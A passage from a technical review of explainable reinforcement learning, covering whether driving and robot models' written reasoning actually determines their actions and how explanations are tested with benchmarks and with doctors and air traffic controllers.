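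Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action, since text can do either without the other. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that write out their reasoning with policies that learned from the same kind of text but write nothing when they run. Both succeeded on about 90 per cent of a set of simulated tasks, so much of the benefit came from training. On real robots, writing out the reasoning worked best, although the policies that didn't write it out were about three times as fast.

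Researchers can test whether an action depends on the model's written reasoning by changing that text and keeping the images the same. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, did this with driving models and found almost no effect. Their model's plans scored 92.6 when compared with recorded driving over three seconds, the same as those of a version trained without reasoning. Replacing the decision in the reasoning with a contradictory one lowered the score only to 92.4, while removing the inputs for the car's motion, recent path and route lowered it to 54.6. Further training by reinforcement learning did not make the reasoning more useful.

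These results may reflect the test more than reasoning in general. A version without any camera images scored 92.9, so continuing the car's present motion must have been enough in most of the scenes. In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Song and colleagues reversed the sideways part of the car's recent path in the input, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for the scene and then planned a manoeuvre that followed the false history.

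Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a seemingly opposite result in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* When they gave a driving model incorrect reasoning, its score for choosing a direction fell from 72.1 to 11.8 per cent. Reversing only the direction words in the model's own reasoning lowered it to 16.8 per cent. But when the model had to draw a path, incorrect reasoning increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. In the direction task, the reasoning has often just stated the command the model has to give, so the model can copy it. A path has to fit the road, and the text rarely specifies where the kerb is. This difference would also explain why the reasoning hardly affected the paths in Song and colleagues' tests.

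Trinh and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot arm fits the same pattern. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so only language identifies the goal. With the right instruction and its own reasoning, the robot succeeded in 97.3 per cent of attempts. With a wrong instruction, it succeeded in 11.5 per cent. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning that the model would have written for the right one, success rose to 59.3 per cent, with improvement on all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. Wrong reasoning also lowered success when the instruction was right, so anyone who can edit the reasoning can make the robot perform worse as well as better.

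*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures dependence differently, by forcing the model to act after only some of its reasoning steps. If this early action is far from the one the model produces after its full reasoning, the remaining steps matter. The paper also tests a faster system in which the reasoning runs separately and can lag behind the robot. This system's actions generally depended less on the text, probably because the text was out of date.

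### When the text and the action disagree

A model may react to any change in its reasoning text, even if the meaning stays the same. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each change in meaning, and expresses the result as a percentage of how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked. Of the four driving models tested, Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, with effects of 14 to 19 per cent. AutoVLA and ORION generally responded more when the reasoning was missing or replaced with dots than when its meaning changed.

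Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car went to the side named in its own unedited text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 in only 71 of 155. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls such a mismatch between a written plan and the physical result an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". Part of Alpamayo's low figure may come from measuring direction by where the path ended. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

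A match between a driving model's text and its path is weak evidence that the path depends on the text. AutoVLA's text and path usually matched, but changing the meaning of the text hardly changed the path. Both probably followed from the same images and driving instruction. In this comparison, someone who checked only whether the car did what its text described would have trusted AutoVLA's reasons the most.

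Reinforcement learning could strengthen or weaken the link between a model's stated reasoning and its path. Alpamayo-1.5, which had this extra training, responded more consistently to changes in meaning than the tested version of its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, which had not been trained this way. But when Foutter and colleagues had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from before and after such training, the paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. The reward depends mainly on the path, so a bad explanation incurs little penalty if the path is good.

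Foutter and colleagues therefore added a reward for consistency. Their critic, Pinocchio, makes five checks, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. The share of outputs that passed all five rose from 43.4 per cent with a reward for the path alone to 61.4 per cent, while the average path error grew from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. They acknowledge that a model could write perfectly consistent text and still calculate its path some other way.

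They then used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 street scenes. With the new training, the text and the path both responded appropriately in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (about 4.5 per cent) for the other models. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because the difference is only two scenes and none of the models had trained on artificial images. The low scores for all the models are more informative than the difference between them.

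Lin and colleagues propose that the model choose an action first and explain it afterwards. With this order, their driving model chose the right direction slightly more often, scoring 74.5 per cent compared with 72.1 when it reasoned first. A simulated robot arm improved from 67.1 to 69.2 per cent. But text that a model produces after choosing an action can't have influenced the choice, so an engineer has to test it like any other post-hoc explanation.

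## How explanations are tested, and whether they help people

Tests of an explanation may measure whether it matches the policy, whether it helps someone predict the policy, or whether it helps someone do a job. An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, an accurate list of the readings behind a recommended drug dose might not help a doctor choose better doses.

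### A measure for each question

Fidelity is the easiest to measure because the tests require no participants. Researchers can count how often a surrogate tree chooses the same action as the policy. To test a ranking of inputs, they can hide the top-ranked inputs and count how often the policy's action changes.

Prediction requires people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had some participants study $K$ examples of a model's decisions with explanations, while others studied examples without them. Everyone then predicted the model's decisions in new cases, and nobody received explanations at that stage, because some explanations give the decision away. The score is

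$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\text{share of correct predictions after studying explanations}}{\text{share of correct predictions without them}}$$

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The choice of test cases matters for a policy that usually does the same thing. Someone who always predicts "forward" for the delivery robot in the earlier staircase example is right 98 per cent of the time, so no explanation could score above 1.02. A useful test would need more cases from the top of the stairs.

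To find out whether people do a job better, researchers often begin with how far advice moves them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, use the formula

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, is advised to give 300 and settles on 200, the advice has an influence of 0.5 because the doctor moved halfway towards it. That figure doesn't show whether 200 was better than 100. Suppose doctors move 0.6 of the way towards safe advice and 0.4 of the way towards unsafe advice. If explanations raise both figures to 0.8, the doctors trust the system more but no longer distinguish safe advice from unsafe. A study that measured only acceptance would count this misplaced trust as a success.

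### How often researchers run these tests

Saulières counted 238 papers directly about explaining reinforcement learning. Only 55 (23 per cent) compared their explanations with those of another method, and 55 (23 per cent) ran a user study. The survey's cut-off year was 2024, so these counts leave out the newer work on robot models and driving.

Most methods that explain a single action by scoring the policy's inputs use saliency maps, which require images, so much less of this research applies to policies that receive pressures or joint angles. Saulières also found 176 works that explain whole policies and 90 that explain single actions, but only 13 that explain a sequence of events, which is what an accident investigator usually needs.

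### XRL-Bench

Some researchers prefer tests without people. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that results from user studies depend on the participants' skill, and that people tend to favour simple explanations. Their benchmark covers policies for six games, including Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs, and applies up to seven input-scoring methods to each.

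One pair of tests replaces inputs with zeros, a few at a time, and measures how often the policy still chooses the same action. Zeroing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest should change many actions, and zeroing the lowest-ranked should change few. Another pair adds a little random noise and measures how far the policy's output moves. A fifth test, stability, checks whether a tiny change in the inputs produces a very different explanation. The table shows part of the results for Lunar Lander.

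| Method | Same action, top inputs zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, bottom inputs zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise on top inputs (higher is better) | Output change, noise on bottom inputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |

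TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed, ranked first of the seven methods on both tests with zeros and fifth on both tests with noise. TabularLIME ranked fifth with zeros and first with noise. An engineer choosing the most faithful method for this policy would first have to decide which kind of disturbance matters.

Zero is also a real value for many inputs. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means the pole is upright, so the test gives the policy a false reading of an upright pole instead of hiding the angle. In a compressed-air plant, a pressure of zero would suggest a burst pipe or a failed sensor. Huber and colleagues had the same problem when they covered parts of Atari screens to test saliency maps.

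The evaluation also gave some methods an advantage. When a method produced negative scores, Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs both with and without the minus signs and kept the better result. Two of the methods produce only positive scores, so they had only one ranking to be judged on.

The benchmark's timings are easier to interpret. On the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while TabularLIME and one other method took about 10 seconds. A robot that acts 50 times a second would make 500 more decisions in those 10 seconds.

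### Running time and size as stand-ins for readability

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) look for a way to compare readable policies without paying people to read them. They use the time a computer takes to calculate one action as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can do well on time, because each action requires following only one path through it, but badly on size.

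Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger networks on classic control tasks, simulated robots and four Atari games with object positions as inputs. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and very small neural networks. They then rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every calculation written out. Before this step, policies of the same type took almost the same time to run whether they had few parameters or many, because the software hid most of the calculations.

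Trees ran faster than networks, which agrees with earlier user studies where people found trees easier to understand than equations or networks, though those studies compared classifiers, not policies. The size measurements fit those studies less well, because some networks were smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues defend this result by citing an argument that a compact network may be easier to understand than a very deep tree. The argument is reasonable but isn't evidence from readers. The measurements therefore agree only partly with people's judgments, and only indirectly, since nobody read the 40,000 programs.

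No type of policy was best on every task. A small network offered the best balance of reward and readability on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on *Pong*. None of the small policies solved *Seaquest*, which had 180 inputs. Some solved HalfCheetah by Kohler and colleagues' threshold, a reward of 3,000, but that is only about a quarter of what the large network in the SMOSE comparison earned.

Neither stand-in reflects what the inputs mean. A tree that tests "feature 13" is as short and fast as one that tests a pole's angle. Replacing `s[0]` and `s[1]` in the example programs with "position" and "velocity" would help a reader, but it would also lengthen the program text, so the programs would score as less readable on length.

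### Automated judges

Language models can turn attribution scores into written explanations and grade those explanations. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested both uses on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They gave language models the state, the action and scores from integrated gradients, then graded the explanations for soundness (whether the reasoning holds together) and fidelity. Simple prompting often produced faulty reasoning. Extra training on good explanations raised the soundness of smaller models' explanations by 58 per cent on average and their fidelity by 52 per cent.

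An automated judge's grades agreed well with those of human raters (rank correlation 0.88), so automated grading could save a lot of labour. However, fidelity here means agreement with the attribution scores, so an explanation that repeats those scores faithfully will get full marks even if they misrepresent the policy.

### Faithful explanations that don't help

In a study with 1,150 online participants, Colin and colleagues found that no standard fidelity measure predicted which explanations would help people. Fidelity tests may therefore be no substitute for testing explanations with people. The models in the study classified images, so the result may not hold for policies, but the saliency methods were of the same kind as those used on policies.

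The benefit depended heavily on the task. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of study, participants with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its answers 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for those without explanations, a ratio of 1.34. On a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, none of the six methods had an overall score above 1. Maps may help when a model relies on an unexpected part of the image, but do little when people can't tell how it interprets that part.

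A control group received maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image but were unrelated to the model. This control matters because any highlight might make participants concentrate harder.

### Intensive-care doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, with 86 intensive-care doctors. For each of 16 patient cases on a computer, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they received no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with a display of the measurements that had contributed most to it.

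The AI's suggestion alone shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen without advice, compared with 85 ml an hour when the suggestion came with an explanation. For the other drug, the explanation made no difference to the shift. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, so a questionnaire would have been a poor measure of the explanations' effect.

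These figures measure influence, since there is no agreed correct dose to compare with. The suggestion alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. The explanations were also basic, and several doctors said the highlighted measurements seemed physiologically implausible. The doctors could not tell from the display whether the attribution method was wrong, the policy was wrong, or the policy had found a pattern doctors don't use.

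Nagendran and colleagues then studied whether explanations protect doctors from unsafe advice. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. After choosing doses, they received made-up AI advice, some of it unsafe, with four kinds of explanation, and could then revise the doses.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra looks were at the advice itself. They looked at each kind of explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few doctors. All the doctors received the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more or fewer errors without the explanations.

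Other research raises concerns about misplaced trust. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment outside medicine in which both good and bad explanations increased the influence of AI advice. In a study of skin conditions, only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners rejected incorrect advice. Explanations also did not protect users of a psychiatric prescribing tool from deliberately poor recommendations.

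Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, which *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Developers hope that a learned policy will improve on current practice, so some of its best recommendations will look unusual. Doctors who reject every unusual dose lose the system's benefit, but accepting them all will sometimes harm a patient. For the study's simulations, an independent panel of specialists confirmed which recommendations were unsafe. A panel can do this for doses that most doctors would consider wrong, but it can't easily identify an unusual dose that is better.

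### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, so they can judge a proposed manoeuvre by the gap it leaves. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, ran simulations with 34 professional controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. When two aircraft were on course to come too close, a program suggested a new heading for one of them. The suggestion came from the controller's own earlier solutions, a model of the group's solutions, or a program optimised by reinforcement learning. The screen showed the heading alone, the heading with a diagram of blocked headings, or both with a written statement of the program's target gap.

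More explanation had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond less favourably when given more. Westin and colleagues suggest that the text helped controllers notice when the program's preferred gap differed from their own. In one Italian scenario, the optimised program aimed for a gap of 7.7 nautical miles. With the full explanation, the nine controllers whose usual gap was closest to this typically left the result unchanged, while the other nine typically changed the gap by 2.57 nautical miles.

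If that interpretation is right, the explanations worked, because they gave controllers a reason to disagree and acceptance fell as a result. However, the evidence comes from groups of seven or nine people and many statistical comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. The controllers also worked on the same two conflicts nine times each.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) studied how controllers use explanations by asking them to think aloud while they watched two simulated agents. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon plans the routes of many aircraft together. Neither uses reinforcement learning. The display marked the aircraft that had affected each decision, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

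The controllers used the marks to find mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a concern because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the 12-knot difference was too small to matter. They also couldn't understand why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have returned to its own route. Hawk's rules made it easier to follow than Falcon, but the controllers still judged it by whether a competent colleague would have done the same. Their trust fell when an agent repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues had no comparison group without the displays, so the size of the displays' effect is unknown.

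Both studies tested displays on their intended users. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) instead interpret the explanations themselves. Their policy steers one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone, and bar charts show the gradient of its highest Q value with respect to each input. The bars for the zone's coordinates are tallest when the aircraft is near the zone, which Mehmeti and colleagues take as a sign that the policy is concentrating on safety.

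A controller might well find this explanation convincing, but the zone is always in the middle of the map. The gradient describes how the value estimate would respond if the zone moved. Because the zone never moved during training, that response is largely an accident of training. An explanation like this could increase a controller's trust without giving any good reason for it.

### Engineers looking for a fault

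Finding a fault tests an explanation clearly, because the repair either works or doesn't. Xiong and colleagues describe a computer-controlled character in a commercial fighting game that kept attacking twice before using a special skill, when it should have attacked once. TabularSHAP scores for the moment of the mistake showed that the main reason was an input marking the skill as unavailable.

The developers traced this to a programming error. After an attack, the software failed to register that the character was still on the ground, so it blocked the skill. Once they fixed the error, the character learned the right sequence. The explanation had led them to check the interface instead of the policy. An engineer could use the same approach to find a sensor that reports a closed valve as open. But the developers' success is a single case with no comparison, and someone who checked the list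 of available skills might have found the error just as quickly.

### Students and experienced operators

The 48 students who solved *Sokoban* puzzles faster with concept explanations and the students who compared *Breakout* players had far less experience with their tasks than a plant operator has with a plant. An explanation may help someone new to a task simply by showing which parts of the situation matter, but a facility manager who has run the same chillers for ten years already knows that. The manager also has a preferred solution to compare with the policy's, much as the air traffic controllers did, and has to compare the two while doing other work.

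Experienced people may also need less explanation. An air traffic controller can often tell from the radar whether a heading is safe without knowing how the program chose it. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers may need less transparency when the advice resembles their own solutions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists.

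Among the 86 intensive-care doctors, years of practice had almost no relation to how closely they followed the AI's advice. They ranged from junior doctors to consultants, but all worked in intensive care, so the comparison leaves out people outside the field, for whom explanations might matter most.

An operator's knowledge helps least when the policy does something unfamiliar. Even an experienced manager could have mistaken the cooling policy's heavier use of the towers for a fault. A test for such operators should therefore include both good and bad unfamiliar decisions, and compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the decision.
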